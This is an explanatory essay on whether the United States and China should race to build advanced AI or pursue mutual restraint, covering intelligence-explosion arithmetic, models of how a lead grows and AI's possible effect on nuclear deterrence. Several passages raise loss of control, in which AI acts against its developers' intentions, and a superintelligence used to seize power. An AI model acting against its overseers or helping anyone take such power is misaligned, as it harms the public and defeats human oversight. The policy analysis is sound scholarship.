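# Advanced AI and the Balance of Power among Great Powers: Racing versus Mutual Restraint

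## The question and the terms it uses

The balance of power is the distribution of military, economic and political strength among states. For most of the Cold War, the two strongest states were the United States and the Soviet Union, each able to destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might shift the balance, because a state whose software can do the work of scientists, engineers and military planners could grow richer and better armed than its rivals. Scholars and officials disagree about whether such a state would also be safer, and about whether the great powers should race one another to build the most capable systems or hold back together.

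The United States and China lead in AI, so most of the argument concerns them. Other places come up in connection with these two. Taiwan, for example, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to lead to war.

### Terms

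Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A system that could draft a contract, design a bridge and run a supply chain as well as professionals do would qualify if it did equally well at most other mental work. Definitions vary, so two people can agree on what a system does and still disagree on whether AGI exists. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, while Rendall and colleagues take the most competent humans as the standard.

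Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not count, because it can do only one thing. A system that outdid the best physicists, programmers and negotiators at their own work would come much closer to meeting the definition.

Many writers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress becomes fast and self-reinforcing. This could turn a fixed delay between rivals into a growing gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the first new generation of AI takes twelve months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Generations arrive at months 12, 18, 21 and 22.5, and in principle an unlimited number would arrive before month 24. A rival on the same path, six months behind, is one generation short at month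 18 and three short at month 22.5. If every generation took twelve months, that rival would never be more than one generation short. Real progress would also run into limits on chips, electricity and time for experiments, and much of the dispute is about how soon.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. According to a post by Mateusz, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term and defined it by the capacity for "complete world domination". Ordinary superiority falls well short of this. Mateusz's examples include Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States was much stronger than its opponents but failed to secure the government it wanted.

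*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sizes of military lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most contests, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with cyberweapons, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear them, because its adversaries would lack second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the standard example of this capability, because an attacker that destroys every silo and airfield but misses a few submarines can still lose its cities.

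States might arm even if none of them wanted to dominate. No authority stands above them, so each has to look after its own safety. The result can be a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so both arm. Suppose Washington builds a large AI system to find weaknesses in American networks before foreign hackers do. The same system can find weaknesses in Chinese networks, so Beijing builds its own, and Washington takes this as proof that it was right to start. AI probably makes the problem worse than missiles did. Satellites can count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so each side has to guess the other's strength.

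Racing means speeding up AI development to get ahead of a rival, with less caution as a result. A company is racing if it cuts a month of safety testing because a foreign competitor is about to release a similar system. Heavy spending on AI is not necessarily racing, for example when a country spends it on its hospitals. Under mutual restraint, rival states each limit or slow AI development on condition that the other does too. They might both cap the number of chips used to train any one system and let inspectors check. A state that slows down alone is taking a different and riskier step.

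In this debate, caution mainly means guarding against loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. This risk sets AI apart from most weapons, since a state could win the race and be harmed by its own AI systems.

### Four claims that are often run together

The case for racing usually arrives as a single argument. It contains at least four claims:

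1. Advanced AI will arrive soon.
2. Whoever has it first gains lasting power over others.
3. Rivals will race whatever one does.
4. Racing is better than seeking an agreement.

Mateusz, who divides the argument in a similar way, notes that people mostly debate whether to race and assume the rest without saying so. But each claim can be true even if the next one is false.

AGI could arrive soon without giving any state lasting power. CNAS argues that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, which might sometimes prove unworkable, and that AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. A rival might also steal the system, or match it before the leading state's army and industries had put it to use. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds that experts fall into three camps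 on these questions. One expects the first state with superintelligence to dominate the rest. Another expects roughly the same pace of progress but thinks humans will lose control, in which case no state gains anything. The third, which is the most varied, expects AI to take over much human work without producing any weapon that lets one state prevail over all others.

Even if the first state to build superintelligence really would dominate, its rivals will not necessarily race. They may not believe it, or may have other priorities. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, do not find China obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. CNAS is a little less sure. It sees AGI moving up Beijing's list of priorities, though AGI does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's. Even clear proof that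 China was racing would not show that it would do so "whatever one does", because a rival that races only in response to the United States looks just like one that would have raced anyway. Mateusz adds that an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to answer.

Even if China would continue after the United States stopped, racing might still be the worse policy. A government that would never stop alone may be willing to stop together with its rival, if each can check on the other. Even without an agreement, a second reckless competitor could add to the danger of losing control of AI. There are also options besides racing and a treaty. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States resilient enough that it would matter less if a rival reached AGI first. Rendall and colleagues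 think joint research on AI safety might succeed where limits on development fail.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and the best-known advocate of racing, accepts all four claims. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of months could be decisive, that the United States should assume an all-out Chinese effort, and that a safety treaty "seems fanciful". He reasons that governments that took AI seriously enough to sign a treaty would also see that dominance was at stake, and would be tempted to break it. Rendall and colleagues start from equally high stakes and conclude that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race. Both inferences are sound, because higher stakes make cheating more tempting and an unrestrained race more dangerous. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether each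 side could detect cheating in time.

### How the debate arose

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate its central idea, that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain control over everyone else. American politicians were speaking of an "AI race" with China by 2020, but Mateusz finds it unclear whether they meant more than ordinary economic competition. *Situational Awareness* popularised the idea of a race for more than economic advantage in 2024, and late that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In March 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy* replied that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage, and proposed a deterrent based on that threat, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

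After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Shortly before a further meeting planned for Shenzhen in November, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not mean that either government expects superintelligence in the sense defined above.

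As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. At the leading AI companies, they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. Rendall and colleagues say the role of these coding agents arguably marks the early stages of an intelligence explosion, though they still class superintelligence as a theoretical possibility. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese developers are some months behind and make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

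### Evidence about something that has not happened

No state has ever had superintelligence, so there is no precedent to study, and forecasts are a poor substitute. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since shortened so quickly that many now expect AGI within a decade.

Much of the literature is strategic argument, which reasons from what states want to what they would do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a collection of such papers, commissioned from specialists in AI and security by Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, and RAND, an American research organisation. CNAS assumes a world in which AGI exists or is close, and describes its method as "informed speculation". Strategic argument can deal with events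 that have no precedent, but able people reach opposite conclusions from the same premises, and no outcome exists to show who is right. Mathematical models are more rigorous. They can show how large the gain from winning must be for racing to be worthwhile, but not how large it actually is.

Engineers can assess parts of the question directly, such as whether better sensors would expose submarines. Their answers are most reliable for known technology, but a superintelligence would matter most for what it invented. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since physics and the time it takes to build things would constrain any inventor, but it is a fair warning against treating a list of known threats as complete.

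Historical evidence shows what governments did when the stakes were real, but the conclusions drawn from it depend on the choice of precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies rather than with electricity and the printing press, and accepting that choice means accepting much of their case for deterrence. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper in applied history, sees two barely controlled races at once, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The nuclear precedent fits the race between companies poorly, because governments ran the bomb programmes.

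*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants act as decision-makers in a simulated national-security crisis. The crisis is acute, and it is also a step towards a world transformed by AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Such games can expose confusions and missing options that an essay would overlook. However, the designers decide what the AI can do, and players don't face the real consequences of a bad choice.

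The remaining evidence concerns the present. Researchers can measure how far American systems are ahead of Chinese ones, but the size of the lead does not show what advantages it will bring. They can also observe how companies and governments act under today's pressures, but much of this conduct is secret, and some of what is public is intended for a rival to see. Engineers can design and test ways to check compliance with an agreement. A working inspection method would remove one common objection to mutual restraint, but it would not show whether either government would let inspectors in.

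## How a lead in AI might become a lead in power

A lead in AI would make a state more powerful only if several other things followed. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the best-known account of them in *Situational Awareness*. In his account, AI takes over AI research, a small lead grows into a large one, science and industry speed up, and within a few years the leader's armed forces outclass everyone else's. Each step depends on an assumption that could fail. If an early assumption fails, the leader would have better software than its rival without having a stronger military.

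### From automated research to military power

The sequence starts with AI that can do an AI researcher's job. Its developer could run many copies at once, so progress would no longer depend on how many gifted people it could hire. But research also needs compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes chiefly from advanced chips. Aschenbrenner calls limited compute for experiments a major bottleneck, but argues that automated researchers could work around it. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer Anthropic, points out that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, because more compute allows more experiments. If the workarounds failed, a country with a million automated researchers and few chips would produce ideas much faster than it could test them.

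Next, the lead has to grow. Aschenbrenner thinks AI systems could go from roughly human level to well above it within a few months. That would help the leader only if its rival could not get the same systems, and in 2024 he was not confident of that. He wrote that American laboratories were so poorly secured that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or the trained model itself, and then start its own intelligence explosion with less caution. His forecast of American dominance therefore depends on a large improvement in security.

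Faster research then has to turn into faster production. Aschenbrenner thinks economies could plausibly grow by tens of percent a year once robots can do physical work. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would be almost fourteen times as large after ten years, while one growing at 3 percent would be about a third larger. This assumes that factories, power stations and mines can expand about as fast as software. If they can't, the advantage may go to whichever country builds fastest. By Aschenbrenner's own account that is China, which in a decade added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

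Aschenbrenner's evidence for the military step is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. For that to be true, each year of the AI lead would have to be worth about ten years of ordinary weapons development.

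The Gulf War shows that a generation's lead in technology can decide a conventional battle. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly AI could create such a lead, since the coalition had spent years building its stealth aircraft and guided bombs and training crews to use them. The coalition also had the limited aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait, and the Iraqi government stayed in power for another twelve years. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear-armed opponent. If he is wrong, the most the leader could achieve against such an opponent is the "subnuclear dominance" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

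Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but argues that a decisive advantage would require only a great many very able scientists working for a few years, not godlike inventions. This is reasonable about invention, but it doesn't address theft or the time it takes to build things. The whole sequence also depends on the state keeping control of its AI.

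### Whether a lead grows or fades

Most of this dispute depends on how fast a gap between rivals widens or closes. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) models this for a leader and a follower that differ in how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Sytsma asks when an early lead fades and when it compounds until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

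A simplified version can be worked by hand. Let G be the natural logarithm of the leader's AI quality divided by the follower's, so that G is zero when they are equal. If the gap changes in proportion to its own size, then after t years

G(t) = G(0) × e^(rt)

where r is the yearly rate. When r is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away. When r is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, and the gap compounds.

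Suppose the leader has a six-month head start, during which G grows by 0.5 a year, the rate in Sytsma's illustrative scenarios. By the end, G is 0.25, which makes the leader's AI about 28 percent better. What happens next depends on r.

| Yearly rate r | Situation | Leader's AI after 2 more years | After 5 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | The rival copies, and G halves about every five years | 21% better | 13% better |
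| +0.10 | Progress compounds slowly | 36% better | 51% better |
| +0.50 | Progress compounds fast | 97% better | 21 times as good |

At the fastest rate, the ratio would exceed ten quadrillion to one after ten years, so that rate could not last that long. The early figures are more useful. Six months after the head start ends, the leader is 26 percent ahead if the rival is copying and 30 percent ahead if progress is compounding slowly. Nobody can measure AI quality precisely enough to distinguish the two, so both governments might be unable to tell which case they were in. Waiting to find out would hurt the follower, since Sytsma finds that a follower's countermeasures work much better while the gap is small.

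The highest rate comes from a chain of estimates. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, Sytsma supposes that automated research quadruples this pace, and half of software progress counts towards quality. Sytsma then assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have imitated what they can. That last figure is very close to what is in dispute. If the leader kept a twentieth, the same calculation would give a rate of about 0.1.

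A lead in AI can widen even while a rival copies the leader. Wide use of AI generates data and experience that improve it, and better AI is used more widely. Suppose the gaps in quality and in use both start at 0.25, and copying alone would shrink each by 14% a year. If each gap also adds 20% of its own size to the other every year, both grow by 6% a year. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion would be sufficient but not necessary for lasting economic dominance.

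Scarce hardware can either slow the leader or help it stay ahead. A country can't use AI it has no machines to run. But a leader that puts its extra income into chips and data centres can expand its capacity faster than a poorer rival, and the shortage then makes it harder for the rival to catch up. The model can't be used to estimate how likely any of this is, because nobody has measured the strength of these feedbacks for AGI. It also leaves out loss of control and assumes AGI can replace human labour completely, so it probably overstates the leader's advantage.

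Long construction times make a short lead less valuable. Sytsma cites 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data-centre project. A government that gained a six-month lead and immediately ordered new factories would still be waiting for them when its rival reached the same level of AI. The lead would produce much hardware only if it lasted longer or if AI greatly shortened construction.

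A rival that stole a finished model would immediately close the gap in quality, and the two sides would then compete on how many copies each could run. Rivals can also keep up by slower means. Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close to American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and partly through loopholes in American export controls on chips. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. That advice makes sense only if a state can recover from being second.

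The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, argues that Chinese laboratories are close enough behind American ones that they would probably follow them to superintelligence. In his view, unless its advantage were decisive immediately, the United States could not expect a monopoly, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the article, adds that getting the bomb first would have mattered enormously in the Second World War, when the rivals were already fighting for survival. It is less clear, he writes, that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War.

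Wang's condition is a little too strict. A compounding lead does not have to be decisive on the first day, as long as it becomes decisive before the rival catches up. The leader could also use that time to stop the rival's programme by force, which Amadori and colleagues describe as part of the case for expecting dominance. Wang's objection still means that advocates of racing have to specify how long the lead would last and what the leader would do in that time.

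### Five ways AGI could change a state's power

In Aschenbrenner's sequence, a lead in AI becomes a lead in power through the economy and the armed forces. CNAS lists five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and domestic political effects. A state could gain through some of these and lose through others, and every gain depends on AGI being worth its cost.

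Economic growth from AI would pay for weapons, aid to allies and more chips. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most economically from AI just because they lead in the most advanced models. Anthropic similarly concedes that China could more than make up for having slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster across its economy and security services.

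A country that leads in AI could gain influence over information by supplying the systems that other countries use to search, teach and govern. It could shape those systems' output on disputed subjects and threaten to cut off access. Buyers can anticipate this, however. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises American policies that assume governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to technology the United States controls. CNAS has evidently drawn a similar lesson, because it urges Washington to offer AGI without needlessly constraining other countries' choices. A state that used its influence crudely could lose customers to a cheaper, less capable competitor.

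The military gains would arrive at very different speeds. Anthropic argues that when a model acquires a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, a government could deploy it in weeks. This claim is most convincing for hacking, where the model is most of the weapon. A drone swarm also needs drones, which an army has to buy, supply and train with, and the army must decide who may order an attack. Even in hacking, an advantage can disappear quickly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April 2026, could find and combine software flaws without human help. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025, so attackers could no longer rely on those bugs.

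Losing control of an AI system would more often lower a state's power than raise it. A system that damaged the networks it ran on would hurt its owner first, and the state that used AI most heavily would have the most to lose. RAND argues that if damaging incidents become common, the value of AI will depend on how much benefit remains after accounting for the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A state could therefore gain on its rival by using a somewhat weaker system more safely. In the worst case, the harm would cross borders and neither state would gain.

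AI could make a government more or less secure at home, and the effect may depend on the kind of government. Mass unemployment could divide a country and distract its leaders from rivals abroad, which is presumably why CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the social effects of AGI. Authoritarian rulers, however, have always needed many people to watch and police the rest, and Anthropic warns that automation may remove this need. A ruler could then survive economic disruption that would bring down an elected government. Even so, Amadori and colleagues think it unclear whether the winner of an AI race could remain stable, whatever its form of government.

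### The case for democracies leading

If AI could entrench a government permanently, it matters a great deal which government gets it first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the hopeful version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amadori and colleagues quote. He suggested that democracies might turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without an equal.

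Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could command robot police and soldiers who never disobey, removing nearly every historical threat to a dictator's rule. He does not claim to know which values are right, and wants democracies to lead because they can correct their mistakes. The argument's strength is that it requires no confidence in any particular American policy, though it does require American institutions to keep working under the pressure superintelligence would create.

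A lead could also give a country time to work on safety. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to check that it can control its AI and still be well in front, while one only two months ahead would be overtaken. Anthropic thinks tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and expects talks with China on safety to go better from that position. The company would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but whatever its motives, the argument depends on whether a government that had just won a large lead would give part of it up, and on whether the effort to win it would undermine the caution it was meant to allow.

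Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, shares this aim but argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) that values do not simply follow from technical superiority. Chinese rules require advanced AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", while the United States has made no comparable effort to decide what democratic AI should do. Drexel's main example is the internet, which American engineers designed to be open but China used for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. Cheap Chinese models could likewise spread further than slightly better American ones.

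Drexel also thinks a lead large enough for hegemony is unlikely, because Chinese laboratories trail by only months and many researchers have grown sceptical of runaway self-improvement. The second reason is the weaker one now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. Drexel wants the United States to keep competing, but to put more effort into the values it builds into AI and into international controls that it could help to write.

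### Why others might resist

States often respond to a very strong power by arming or forming alliances against it, which scholars of international relations call balancing. Russia and China have both built up their forces since 1991 despite American dominance. A government that expected to be permanently weaker would have an even stronger reason to act while it still could. Aschenbrenner expects this, and proposes that once the United States is certain to win, it should promise not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. But Beijing would have to trust the promise just as it was losing any means of enforcing it.

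Countries that are friendly to Washington may hedge too. *The AI Balance of Power*, a CFR analysis by Segal, describes how the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea each hope to depend less on the two leaders by becoming strong in some part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, Segal thinks they may never catch up. A fast enough intelligence explosion would leave no time for balancing. Here again, the advocates of dominance and their critics disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve.

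In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes on AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, we should assume that the United States would still control it. The dilemma is real but not conclusive, because AI might be powerful enough to transform an economy and still be controllable. The case for racing depends on that middle range existing and lasting for some time.

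### Who would hold the power

An American or Chinese lead in AI could give power to a small group within the country rather than to the country as a whole. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, argues that whoever set a superintelligence's goals could use it to strengthen their own position, and might achieve economic, political or military dominance if no other power held them back. Aschenbrenner presents an obedient robot army as a danger of dictatorship, but an elected leader who controlled one would also no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

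In the United States, the group might be a company. The federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The leading developers also understand their systems better than regulators do, so a government might learn of a breakthrough late. Segal warns that a company with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. Even without seizing power, companies could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

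Governments still have a great deal of power over companies. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Yet at the same time, the armed forces were still relying on Anthropic's model, Claude, to support operations in Iran.

Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies, and counts the stability of this relationship as an advantage in the competition. The party's control would make a Chinese company less likely to challenge the state, and would also leave fewer people able to object if the party's leaders used superintelligence to make their own rule permanent.

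## Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to the dominance that Aschenbrenner and others expect superintelligence to bring. Even a state far ahead in wealth and arms might not dare to invade a rival that could destroy several of its cities. If AI could remove that threat, one state might be able to dictate to the rest.

The political scientist James Fearon explains why nuclear weapons let a weak country deter a strong one in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of the 2025 Perry World House collection. Before nuclear weapons, a small country needed a strong ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares the old kind of conflict to a wrestling match, in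 which size and strength matter most, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country with weaker conventional forces can therefore outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

Nuclear deterrence doesn't protect all of a country's interests. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States had too little at stake to risk a nuclear exchange. They expect that, if deterrence holds, a nuclear power that lost the race to AGI would lose much of its influence abroad but could still defend its own territory. A government might spend a great deal to avoid losing that influence, even though the loss would fall far short of conquest.

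To escape a rival's nuclear deterrent, a state would have to find the rival's submarines, track its mobile launchers, shoot down its missiles after launch, or stop its launch order from getting through. A real attack would probably combine all four.

### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons are usually hardest to find when they are on submarines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it and shipping adds noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

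AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals that human analysts would miss, such as sonar echoes, the slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and traces of a wake in satellite radar images. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that a large constellation of radar satellites could expose moving submarines, and that satellite lasers could detect even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface. The lasers would need clear weather, and both methods would give only temporary sightings. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on underwater drones to follow each submarine once a satellite has found it.

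Today's drones have little endurance, and an attacker would need enormous numbers of them to find a rival's submarines, many in waters that the rival patrols. The rival could jam the drones' sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion that the rival could even keep its missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Knowing a submarine's approximate position would not be enough, because the attacker would have to use warheads across a wide stretch of ocean. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, describes this as a severe limit for China, which has only about 600 warheads.

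Soviet submarines were vulnerable from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking them. They were noisier than American submarines and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this never gave the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union, but it does show that a navy can fall behind for years. He cites a study in which Tom Stefanick predicts that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years. That prediction could be wrong if research moves faster than the study assumes.

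### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is well suited to looking for them. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and it could train image-recognition software on pictures of the launchers from military parades in Beijing.

In most published models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, and that area grows with the time since the launcher was last seen. If a launcher can travel at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction, then thirty minutes after a satellite sees it, it could be anywhere in a circle of almost 2,000 square kilometres. After three minutes, the circle is only about 20 square kilometres. So if AI cut the delay between sighting and attack from thirty minutes to three,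 the attacker would have to bombard only a hundredth of the area.

The defender can enlarge the area again by making the trucks faster. It can also build decoys and tunnels or hang netting over roads, and in a crisis it could attack the satellites. Most of these measures are cheap and don't require good AI. However, Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep the trucks at known bases in peacetime. A surprise attack could destroy them there, leaving only a few submarines at sea to find. To prevent this, the defender would have to keep more of its trucks on the road all the time, which would cost more and increase the risk of accidents.

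### Shooting down missiles

A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of success. Winter-Levy says Washington is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly could not stop Russia's.

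AI could predict a missile's path more accurately, help design lighter interceptors, and get better at telling warheads from decoys. But to learn to tell them apart, it would need good data on the rival's decoys, and the rival would hide or falsify that data.

Interceptors in orbit circle the Earth, so only a small share of them are close enough to a given launch site at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the United States would need more than 1,600 to be sure of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18. Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000. At that ratio, it could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one place, or fewer missiles if they were faster modern ones. It might stop the missiles that survived a first strike, but a full salvo could overwhelm it.

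Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived some other way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon thinks American missile defence was part of the reason. He also asks why a state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices, given how many drugs smugglers get across borders. Hendrycks and colleagues note that during the Cold War the superpowers saw that effective defences could make a first strike more tempting, and agreed to limit them in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

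### Disrupting nuclear command

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and communication links. AI could help locate the mobile and airborne command posts. It would help little against bunkers 700 metres underground, because they could survive a direct nuclear hit.

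Hacking is the more plausible threat and the hardest to assess from outside. AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws. Pimpale doubts that hackers could shut down a warning system outright, but thinks they could delay a decision or make leaders less confident in the system's reports. Fearon recommends isolating nuclear systems from other networks more rigorously, and adds that a break in communications would be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before their owner restored contact.

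The attacker would also have to use malware that it had never tried on the real target, because a test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. It could practise on a simulation, but the simulation's accuracy would be limited by how much the attacker knew about one of its rival's most secret systems.

Some countries have also prepared to retaliate without orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Goldstein and Salib think more countries might build such systems, or let more officers order a launch, if AI seemed to threaten their leaders. Killing the leaders would then achieve less, but an accidental or unauthorised launch would be more likely.

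### Whether more data would reveal everything

Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence depends largely on sensor fusion, the combining of readings from many instruments into a single picture. *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by RAND researcher Edward Geist, argues that no computer, however powerful, can be relied on to get this picture right. Herbert Lin explains Geist's two reasons in a 2025 review, also called *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

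One problem is that the data may be false, because a sensor can fail or an enemy can plant misleading signals. Analysts therefore need a theory of which data to ignore, but they can't simply derive it from more data, since an enemy may have planted that too.

The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose two sensors each detect 20 objects, and an operator needs to match the detections. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair them. A standard method can find the best pairing without checking every one, but nobody has found a method that is fast in every case when there are three or more sensors. A real search would involve many more objects, all moving, and its results would be useless if they came too late.

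Lin sees two ways around this. The proof of difficulty applies only to the worst cases, which may never arise, and an approximate answer is often much easier to compute. Neither helps much in planning a first strike, because a defender can use decoys to make the problem harder, and an approximate answer that gets even one submarine wrong may not be good enough.

Complexity arguments can also rest on unproven assumptions. One is the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns how long certain hard problems must take to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. A method can beat exponential growth and still be far too slow to use, so such a result doesn't make those problems easy. But it is a reason to put more weight on Geist's point about false data, which no algorithm can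 remove.

AI may help the side hiding nuclear weapons even more than the side searching for them. Insight Turkey's review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine fake signals, doctored images and objects built to fool recognition software. The defender can test these tricks against simulated attacks on its own weapons, which it knows better than the attacker does. An analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could imitate missile submarines. According to the analysis, any lead that either side gains is likely to be short and hard to judge at the time.

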